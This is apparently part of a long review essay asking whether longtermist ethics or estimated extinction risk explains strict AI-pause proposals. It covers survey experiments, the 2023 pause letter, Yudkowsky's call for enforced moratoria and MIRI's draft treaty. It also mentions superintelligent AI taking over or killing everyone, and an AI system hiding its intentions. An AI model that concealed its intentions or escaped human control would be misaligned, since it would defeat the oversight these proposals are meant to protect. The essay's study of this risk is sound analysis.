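The reminder is the best test of this. It tells participants only what they could have worked out for themselves, and four sentences are unlikely to change anyone's values. Yet it raised the British figure from 23% to 50%, over two-fifths of the way to the existential risk group's 86%. In the American sample, it closed just under a third of the gap. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws attention to them.

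Some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The zebra and sterility versions contain no such hint, and three of their four results also show a clear rise. The fourth rise, among Americans asked about sterility, could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues think people focus less on immediate suffering when the victims are animals or when nobody dies. But people may also value zebras mainly as a species and humans mainly as individuals, which would be a difference in values.

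Half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad after the reminder. Part of the remaining gap seems to come from how good people expect the future to be. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. When Schubert and colleagues told people that the future would be wonderful, the gap between the British public and the existential risk group shrank to 18 points. That version also mentioned the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture, which may have swayed some people who care little about future happiness.

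Attention and expectations therefore explain much of the difference, and values may explain the rest. Most of the public value something beyond the lives of people now alive if they believe the future will be very good. They are less sure that extra lives are good in themselves. The 183 Americans answered, on average, close to the midpoint of the scale when asked whether a new happy person makes the world better.

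### How little the question requires

Finding extinction uniquely bad is a long way from strong longtermism. Suppose again that someone thinks extinction is *k* times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and count those deaths as 1. A catastrophe that kills 80% then costs 0.8, and going on to extinction costs a further *k* − 0.8. The further loss is greater when

*k* − 0.8 > 0.8

which is true for any *k* above 1.6. (The threshold is somewhat higher for someone who also counts the misery of the survivors.) A grandparent with a *k* of 2 and a strong longtermist with a *k* of seven million give the same answer, so the 86% cannot tell us how many of the existential risk group were strong longtermists.

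If their answers are taken literally, three-quarters of the British sample had a *k* below 1.6 when nobody mentioned the future. By the earlier formula, such a person would accept a delay of at most about 2.3 years to cut extinction risk by one percentage point. This counts against the suggestion that many ordinary parents and grandparents would accept a ten-year delay, though about a quarter of the sample might answer differently after being reminded of the future.

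It would be a mistake to infer people's policy views from how bad they think extinction is. Someone can find extinction uniquely bad and oppose a pause in AI development because they think it would fail. Someone else can find extinction no worse than the death toll implies and still want a pause to protect their children. Schubert and colleagues argue that if extinction is uniquely bad, technology policy should become more cautious and people should be prepared to make substantial sacrifices, but they did not ask participants whether they agreed.

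### Attempts to change people's priorities

No independent team seems to have repeated the 80% comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated a simpler question, whether extinction would be bad at all. In 2019, 78% of Americans had said yes. In the new samples, 66% to 69% of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants said yes. The new participants could also answer "neither good nor bad", which may explain why the American figure fell.

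Coleman and colleagues focused more on how people rank extinction against other problems. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Moss's warning about questions that people find easy to agree with applies to the first result.

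The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the top priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. A strong longtermist would set the threshold far lower.

Two experiments tried to lower the threshold at which people consider extinction the top priority. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans began by saying how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before it became the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more vivid, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants then weighed extinction against five current problems on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups hardly differed (0.64 and 0.54).

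In the other experiment, some of the 568 American participants took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value, one of the premises of the argument for strong longtermism. They practised calculating it in three examples, and Coleman and colleagues told them to use it in their answers. Their priorities did not change either (−0.69 with the course, −0.68 without). But the course lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them than before thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority.

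Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. That is plausible for short lessons like these, but the two control groups' average answers to much the same question differed by 1.2 points. People in the first experiment had just considered a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have made extinction seem more pressing. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine how much weight participants gave to people already alive, so the experiments can't show whether a person-affecting view kept priorities from changing.

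### Teaching longtermism

Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, tested the effects of teaching people longtermism. They randomly assigned 1,033 participants to read four pages of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, watch ten minutes of a lecture by him, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then rated seven statements about people living between a thousand and a million years from now. One was MacAskill's definition of longtermism as a key moral priority, so the scale does not isolate the strong view.

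The lecture raised agreement by 0.43 standard deviations, which puts the average viewer above about two-thirds of the control group. The reading raised it by half as much. The lecture also increased support for laws to protect people living a thousand or more years from now, but the reading had no clear effect on that support.

A second experiment, with 969 people, also tested behaviour. One participant chosen at random would receive $10, and everyone decided in advance how much of it they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that makes longtermist grants. Both the lecture and the reading, which now came with a short writing task, increased donations by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the reading no longer clearly changed beliefs, and the change in beliefs after the lecture accounted for only about 14 cents of extra giving. In a third experiment, with 844 people,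 the lecture again strengthened longtermist beliefs.

These results show that a short lecture can make people somewhat more longtermist, at least for a few minutes. The control group heard nothing about future people, so a talk about our duties to our grandchildren might have worked as well as MacAskill's arguments.

Syropoulos and colleagues report that just under a quarter of participants in earlier studies scored at least 75 out of 100 for both near and distant generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found a similar share, about 20%, across eight studies with 6,866 people, using a scale that measures high and equal concern for all future generations. Neither figure is comparable with the 46% of effective altruists who accepted strong longtermism, because these studies used different and weaker statements.

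Such scales also do not reliably distinguish real concern from politeness. In one of the eight studies, 903 Americans expressed about as much concern for people 10,000 years away as for people 100 years away. The researchers had predicted a decline, but the answers were bunched near the top of the scale, which left little room for one. Similarly, in *Responsibility to future generations*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) reanalysed European polls from 2009 to 2011 and found that majorities in 33 of 34 countries supported reforms to help future generations even if they required "some sacrifices now", which the pollsters did not specify.

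None of these experiments changed how much weight people gave to the future and then measured support for a pause in AI. A researcher could do this by giving half the participants Schubert's reminder and asking everyone whether they would accept a ten-year delay that cut extinction risk by one percentage point but led to hundreds of millions of deaths. If giving more weight to the future increases support for a pause, people who saw the reminder should be more willing to accept the delay. A test with similar participants would not show how policymakers think. Most participants in these experiments came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and few of them are likely to draft laws or run AI companies.

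### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk from AI, another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

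The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount, which could be chance, in the third. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

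One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a slight rise instead, and its results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. If headlines about extinction distract individual readers, the effect is therefore probably small.

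The critics can still be right about institutions. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose what they inspect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

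Warnings about extinction may not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. The polling company Engagious showed messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), similarly recommends starting with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moving on to the attack on Hugging Face, and leaving future catastrophes until last. Focus groups are too small and too dependent on who attends to show how the public would respond, but the advice may affect which reasons campaigners give in public.

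## What the policy proposals ask for and the reasons they give

The strictest AI proposals, most of which are public, range from a one-sentence warning to a draft treaty that permits military strikes. None of them is based on a count of future people, although future generations should feature in supporters' reasons if strong longtermism lies behind the proposals.

### Bostrom's paper on surveillance

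Critics often cite "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019), which is hardly about AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb whatever the punishment, the police would have to catch nearly all of about 8,000 people before they acted.

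To show what that might take, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings, and officers can send police or a drone if it flags something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom writes that he offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments about global surveillance, and warns that despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion. He suggests starting with much smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons. In 2023 Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, overstated his recommendations when it claimed that he "has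 advocated for a global surveillance network" and that for him the ends justify the means.

But Bostrom does say his argument is a reason to strengthen both surveillance and global governance. He thinks it may be too late to act once a danger is obvious, so states might build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He also says the protection might be worth a somewhat higher risk of totalitarianism. He says almost nothing about the downsides, which he considers well known. Critics can fairly read the paper's emphasis as a case for these measures, as the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* does.

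The argument also doesn't depend on future generations. Bostrom counts a disaster as "civilizational devastation" if it kills at least 15% of people or more than halves world output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, so someone who cared only about the living would have ample reason to prevent such a disaster. He mentions AI mostly as one of several technologies that might be a black ball.

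### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's answer

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't quickly pause voluntarily, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that made new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

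The letter gives no probability of an existential catastrophe from AI and does not mention future generations. It asks whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, eventually replace us, or take control of our civilisation. A longtermist would worry about the last two, but so would anyone who expected them to happen soon.

Information Age argued that longtermism was "lurking behind" the letter and called the institute a longtermist organisation. That may fairly describe some of the people who run it, but it doesn't explain why more than 27,000 people had signed by early May. The signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI's abilities. The letter cites both Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a paper Gebru co-wrote on the harms of large language models. Gebru and her co-authors still objected to the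 letter because they thought it drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from companies that exploit people and concentrate power.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), in which it called present harms such as discrimination and misinformation "deeply concerning". It also stressed that companies could continue most AI research and keep selling existing products, and that only the few able to train the largest systems would have to wait. It admitted that the regulation it hoped for would take longer than six months.

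The laboratories did not pause. The letter had more than 30,000 signatories by September, when the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (March 2023), he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He would have liked to exempt systems trained only on biology, but not if the exemption made the ban harder to agree on. Under his proposal, governments would shut down large clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as training methods improved. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training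 runs.

His reason was that superhuman AI, built under anything like present conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wrote of a parent's grief at seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not grow up. This reasoning does not require concern for people who do not exist yet.

### From a single sentence to a draft treaty

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no particular policy proposal, so the heads of companies building the most powerful AI systems could sign it without promising to stop building them.

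PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty, overseen by an international agency, to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that the systems are safe. The group cites risks ranging from misinformation and job losses to extinction.

A draft published the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. It borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and its moratorium would last until experts and policymakers were confident that more powerful systems were safe. The reason given in the preamble is that advanced AI could bring catastrophe on "all humankind", and that this danger is at least as serious as nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics.

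By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban. Its Superintelligence Statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. The statement gives as reasons that people could lose their economic value, freedoms and control over events, that national security could suffer, and that humanity could die out. It does not explain how governments would enforce the ban.

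MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has gone into the most detail. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which responds to members of Congress and others who asked what laws would help. In the draft, MIRI admits that it has little expertise in policy or international law and calls its numerical limits guesses.

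*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a longer version, followed in November 2025. The draft on the book's website would create an agency with a 15-member council and guarantee seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The November version would start with the United States and China, and each could block the other's decisions.

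### How MIRI's agreement would work

The agreement would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which inspectors would monitor. Training GPT-4, which was released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ calculations, over ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Countries would have to find any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that this limit is roughly the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, which is far above what most people own.

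Limiting chips would not be enough, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that training requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To offset that, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years. Governments would eventually need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

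They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Research on narrower uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue.

If there were credible evidence that a country or group was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the facilities with cyber weapons or military force. MIRI would require attackers to limit the harm to others, explain themselves publicly and end the attack once work on superintelligence stopped. The council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

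The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree on what works, and there are strong protections against misuse. Members would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time the others could act to prevent it from being able to build superintelligence.

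Scher and colleagues base their public case on a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts. They call this risk unacceptable and note that regulators, for instance in the nuclear industry, take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. MIRI itself puts the risk higher, describing catastrophe in its summary as "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods.

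The preamble on the book's website warns of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The second half is the closest these proposals come to a longtermist reason, because it treats the end of humanity as a loss in addition to the deaths. But most people who want their country or family to continue would agree that it is an additional loss, and the preamble does not mention how many people might live in the future.

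### Comparing the proposals

The table applies the four measures from the first section, with reversibility shown by how the restrictions could end.

| Proposal | Cost | Coercion | Duration | Reversibility | Stated risk | Whose interests the reasons cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | New systems beyond GPT-4 | Voluntary, then a government moratorium | At least 6 months | Easy to lift | No figure | People now alive, civilisation |
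| Yudkowsky's TIME article, March 2023 | All large training runs | Air strikes, some risk of nuclear war | Indefinite | No exit terms | Near certainty | Everyone now alive, especially children |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | None | None | Nothing to reverse | No figure | Humanity |
| Compute cap treaty, 2023 | Training above a set scale | International treaty | Until experts and policymakers are confident | Depends on their judgement | At least as severe as nuclear war | All humankind |
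| PauseAI | New general systems beyond GPT-4 | Treaty and international agency | Until developers show safety | Depends on what counts as proof | No single figure | Mainly people now alive |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | A ban with no stated enforcement | Until scientists and the public agree | Depends on both groups | No figure | People now alive, humanity |
| MIRI's agreement, November 2025 | New training above 10²⁴ calculations, related research | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort | Potentially decades | Regular reviews, exit after a year | Argues from 10%, believes more | Everyone now alive, humanity |

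*(The table omits Bostrom's 2019 paper, which proposes no policy on AI.)*

The proposals rank differently on each measure. The ban in the Superintelligence Statement could last as long as MIRI's agreement, since scientists may not reach a consensus for decades, but it would let companies develop more capable AI short of superintelligence. MIRI's agreement is the most intrusive day to day, yet it has clearer terms for review and withdrawal than Yudkowsky's article. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to catch up, which would give others more time to stop it. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, which makes the halt easier both to lift and to break.

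### Moral horizon or p(doom)

In these texts, a proposal's strictness varies with how likely its supporters think disaster is, not with how far into the future their moral concern extends. The strictest proposals come from people who think disaster is likely or nearly certain, but their stated moral reasons differ little from those behind the milder ones. Nearly all the proposals, strict or mild, appeal to the survival of humanity or of people now alive.

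The sample is small, though, and most of the proposals give no probability. The two strictest are also closer to one piece of evidence than two, because Yudkowsky helped found the institute that published the draft agreement.

Still, the link makes sense, because people who are nearly certain they will die have reason enough to want a ban. A LessWrong commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought support for Yudkowsky's ideas was ultimately "a question of probabilities". The commenter wrote that nearly everyone would call the ideas deranged if the risk were about 1%, and that everyone would join a war on thinking machines if it were 50% or more.

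People who give high estimates of catastrophic risk from AI don't always propose strict policies. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, as giving a 20% chance of catastrophe, and he signed the pause letter. They quote Dario Amodei as giving between 10% and 25%, but he heads Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful systems. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he called for slower progress, which is much less strict than a ban.

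Elon Musk signed the pause letter and has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but he also runs an AI company. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he does so because others would build superintelligence without him. For people like Musk, support for a halt may depend mostly on whether they think it could work. Two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about a ban because one expects China, or a rival company, to ignore it.

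Not all longtermists favour a halt. Bostrom, whose fourteen warnings about pauses are described earlier, and Tyler Cowen, who wants faster progress, both care about the distant future but disagree with MIRI about how to protect it.

Timing also counts against longtermism as the main cause. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, but Nanda later recalled that few people were calling for a pause even in early 2022. Public demands multiplied after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The longtermist view had been available for nearly twenty years, so something else must have triggered the surge, and rapid progress in AI is the obvious candidate. Longtermism may still have mattered earlier by giving people a reason to study AI risk when few others did. Those people then had proposals ready when the public became interested.

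### Delays that need future people

The 10% figure is a problem for Scher and colleagues because, on the earlier formula for people alive today, someone with a p(doom) of 10% should accept a delay of at most about 14 years, even if it removed the whole risk. By that formula, a halt of several decades would do more harm than good.

There are several ways to defend the longer halt. One is to use MIRI's real view of the danger. At a p(doom) of 50%, a 20-year pause would have to cut the risk by only about eight percentage points to be justified. Another is to expect fewer cures from AI. A third is to hold that exposing people to a deadly risk is worse than failing to save them. Regulators don't usually let a company run a 10% risk of killing the public, even if its product might save more lives, and the comparison with nuclear safety suggests that Scher and colleagues think roughly this way.

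The remaining option is to count future generations. A reader who accepts only the 10% figure, expects AI to end most deaths and rejects that moral distinction would have to count them to justify a halt of several decades. This is the best support the proposals offer for the critics' suspicion, but it is limited because Scher and colleagues ask for the power to halt AI for decades and leave governments free to end the halt sooner. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but worry that it might not be enough.

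Some longtermists have discussed far longer delays. Ord and MacAskill have both written about a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. MacAskill has suggested it might last a million years. Only someone who cares about future people could want that, since nobody alive today would see it end without radical life extension. But the long reflection is a philosophical idea about what a safe civilisation should do next, and none of the proposals in the table would have governments enforce one.

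### Whether "extreme" is a fair word

Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their plan, including the ban on research and the length of the halt, "might seem extreme". "Extreme" can mean that a policy is far outside normal practice, or that it is out of proportion to the danger.

Critics can make a good case against both restricting research and risking nuclear war. Governments normally let scientists study and publish what they like, and Scher and colleagues agree that restrictions are usually a bad idea. The nuclear war Yudkowsky would risk could kill billions of people, and many experts think the disaster he wants to prevent is unlikely.

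A long ban would also be hard to enforce without giving governments dangerous powers. Most countries lose money to tax havens, yet they have failed to get rid of them. A country that secretly built advanced AI might gain far more than a tax haven does, so a ban would need much stronger enforcement than any tax treaty. If computing became cheaper despite the restrictions, inspectors would have to watch more and more people. The institutions created to enforce the ban might outlast the danger.

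Temporary restrictions can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power stations for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. The problem could be worse for AI, where a ban might never end if lifting it required proof that a very capable system is not hiding its intentions, because nobody knows how to prove this.

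Scher and colleagues take the fear of authoritarianism seriously but think the present course is riskier. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, an inspection agency would create its dangers long before the concentration of power it is meant to prevent could occur.

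Defenders also argue that states already accept many of the same measures for other technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice. Inspectors use cameras to monitor nuclear sites around the clock. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Countries can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, so the twelve months in MIRI's proposal is stricter but has precedent.

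The 2023 letter has milder precedents. Biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and then resumed the experiments. The Future of Life Institute cites this as a pause that helped the field by earning public trust.

Even military force has a precedent. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would help Iraq build nuclear weapons, though the UN Security Council condemned the attack. MIRI cites the part of the UN Charter that allows military action to keep the peace. But the Charter requires the Security Council to authorise such action beforehand, whereas MIRI's council would review afterwards whether an attack had been justified.

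The comparison with weapons treaties is weakest when it comes to what countries would have to give up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries build nuclear power stations, and the biological weapons treaty allows medical research. MIRI's proposal would also protect many uses of AI, but it would stop work on more capable general systems, from which many people expect the greatest benefits. The useful and dangerous versions of general AI may come from the same training run, in which case banning the dangerous one would also ban the useful one.

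Weapons treaties can also survive some failures. MIRI points out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention against them, which has no inspectors. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so the agreement it proposes would have to succeed every time, which is why it wants stricter enforcement than earlier treaties had. Those treaties are therefore poor evidence that such an agreement could hold for decades.

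The dispute over proportion therefore depends on p(doom). *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* likewise says that people disagree about which regulations are proportionate because they differ on how likely uncontrollable AI is. If MIRI is right that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, the agreement it proposes is proportionate, provided it could work. But if the risk is 1%, a halt of several decades is hard to defend to people now alive.

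If "extreme" means far from normal practice, Yudkowsky's article and MIRI's agreement are extreme in their cost, coercion and duration. The word fits the 2023 letter poorly and does not fit the extinction statement at all. The Superintelligence Statement falls in between. It asks for a ban that could last indefinitely, but on something that does not exist yet and that most Americans, according to the polls cited earlier, do not want companies to build without proof of safety.

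### Reasons chosen for an audience

People write proposals to win support, so the reasons they publish may not be the ones that persuaded them. For example, MIRI thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, but an argument from a 10% chance can reach readers who would dismiss a higher number. Scher and colleagues also tell readers who don't fear misaligned AI that a halt would help with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. This isn't dishonest, since they also state their own view.

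Open letters are even less informative about motives. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter with a few outside experts, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The institute acknowledged that some of them disagreed with parts of it. The letter therefore shows which reasons thousands of people were willing to put their names to, but any signatory could have had other reasons.

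A longtermist trying to persuade a government would probably not mention the 10⁴⁵ future lives, and neither would someone who had never believed in them. Yudkowsky may well have meant both what he wrote in TIME about a child who might not grow up and his remark, quoted earlier, about a viable breeding population, which concerned reaching the stars.

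## Interviews, disputes and funding inside the field

People have less reason to choose their arguments tactically when talking to colleagues who already take AI risk seriously. Interviews and online disputes since 2021 record many such conversations, and in some of them a person states their moral view, their estimate of the risk and the policy they prefer.

### What AI safety experts call mistakes

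Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). He asked how human-level AI might arrive, how it could lead to catastrophe, what the field should do, and what it had got wrong. He looked for a mix of opinions and backgrounds, and for senior people he could easily reach. All the interviewees accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk. Nobody from MIRI was available, which is a serious gap because many interviewees criticised MIRI.

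| Mistake | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Pushing views that are too extreme or weird | 4 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |

These figures are minimums because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. The experts also disagreed with each other. One explicitly rejected the worry about extreme views, and David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the field was too timid about saying that AI might take over. One expert supported a pause.

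The objections to a pause were practical. Nora Belrose argued that researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models, that progress might be dangerously fast once the pause ended, and that some development would move to places with looser rules. None of these points depends on a particular view about future generations.

Two of the eight who complained of insularity said that people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power, on the grounds that extinction was "infinitely more important". A strong longtermist could easily reason that way, so this is some evidence that longtermism has affected whom the field works with.

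Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, remarked that she thought people had developed longtermism basically so that AI safety would come out as the most important cause in effective altruists' calculations. If she is right, fear of AI came before the moral theory, whereas the critics claim the reverse. She offered this as her own impression, and the history is mixed, since Bostrom's moral argument is much older than the word "longtermism". Her remark does show that a leading campaigner for a pause can be dismissive of longtermism.

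Not everyone in the field regrets its insularity. Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement because he fears that any law it won would leave out existential risk. He also worries that the field would lose its credibility as a source of expertise.

### The dispute over Epoch and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, with funding from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. In April 2025 three of its staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to start Mechanize. In their announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *You Better Mechanize* (2025), they said the company would build simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs, with the aim of automating the whole economy "as soon as possible". They expected this to bring great abundance, and pointed out that workers worldwide earn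 about $60 trillion a year.

Many people in AI safety felt let down, and the argument soon spread to Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who was staying. He had written on X that he put the chance that AI turns out bad for humans at 15%, but was not very concerned about a violent takeover. He worried more that a few people would gain too much power, or that humans would gradually lose influence. On balance he wanted faster development. He said it could matter a great deal to some of his older relatives whether rapid AI-driven growth came in ten years or twenty. He was not willing to risk his own life, his family's or other living people's for slightly better odds of avoiding a long-term disaster.

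Sevilla also gave a revealing hypothetical answer. He would refuse to wait 100 years even if that cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%. If the wait cut the risk by a factor of 100, he would consider it seriously. (He doubted that anyone faces such a choice.)

Someone who counts only people now alive should refuse both offers, because nearly everyone alive today would die before AI arrived. A strong longtermist should accept both, since by Bostrom's arithmetic a cut of 14 percentage points in existential risk would justify a delay of 140 million years. Sevilla's answers fall between these positions, which suggests that he gives future people some weight but not enough to outweigh everyone alive today. The comparison is rough because his 15% figure covers more than existential catastrophes.

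Sevilla's estimate of 15% was above the 10% that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or severe disempowerment in the latest AI Impacts survey, although the survey's question was narrower. A strong longtermist could share his estimate and still want the opposite policies. But Sevilla also favoured speed because of his factual beliefs. He thought AI would go better if many developers built it openly and society adopted it gradually, and he opposed treating it like a military technology.

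People arguing about Sevilla disagreed about which of these mattered more. One participant concluded that existential risk had little influence on Sevilla's choices. Neel Nanda replied that Sevilla did care about it and mainly disagreed about facts, such as which dangers are most likely. Nanda added that a person can trade a little of one thing they value for a lot of another and still value both. Another critic thought Sevilla's support for faster AI would be unjustified even if the chance of doom were one in a million, unless future people count for almost nothing. This objection is only about values, because it applies at almost any p(doom). Nanda answered that he cared about humanity's future too, but rejected moral views on which present concerns "round down to zero".

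Some readers were troubled that Sevilla had mentioned his own family, since effective altruists are supposed to count everyone equally. One compared him to a politician, who should not give a law's effect on his mother more weight than its effect on other voters. Another pointed out that nothing Epoch does could help Sevilla's relatives without helping nearly everyone else alive, so the real trade-off was between present and future people, and anyone who is not a longtermist might choose as he did.

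Besiroglu and Erdil's reasons depended more on timing. They did not expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045, and thought most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work. Mowshowitz considers the date of superintelligence one of the main points of disagreement. If superintelligence is far off, automating ordinary jobs sooner could bring large benefits at little extra risk, but if it is close, working on that automation could speed its arrival and leave less time to prepare.

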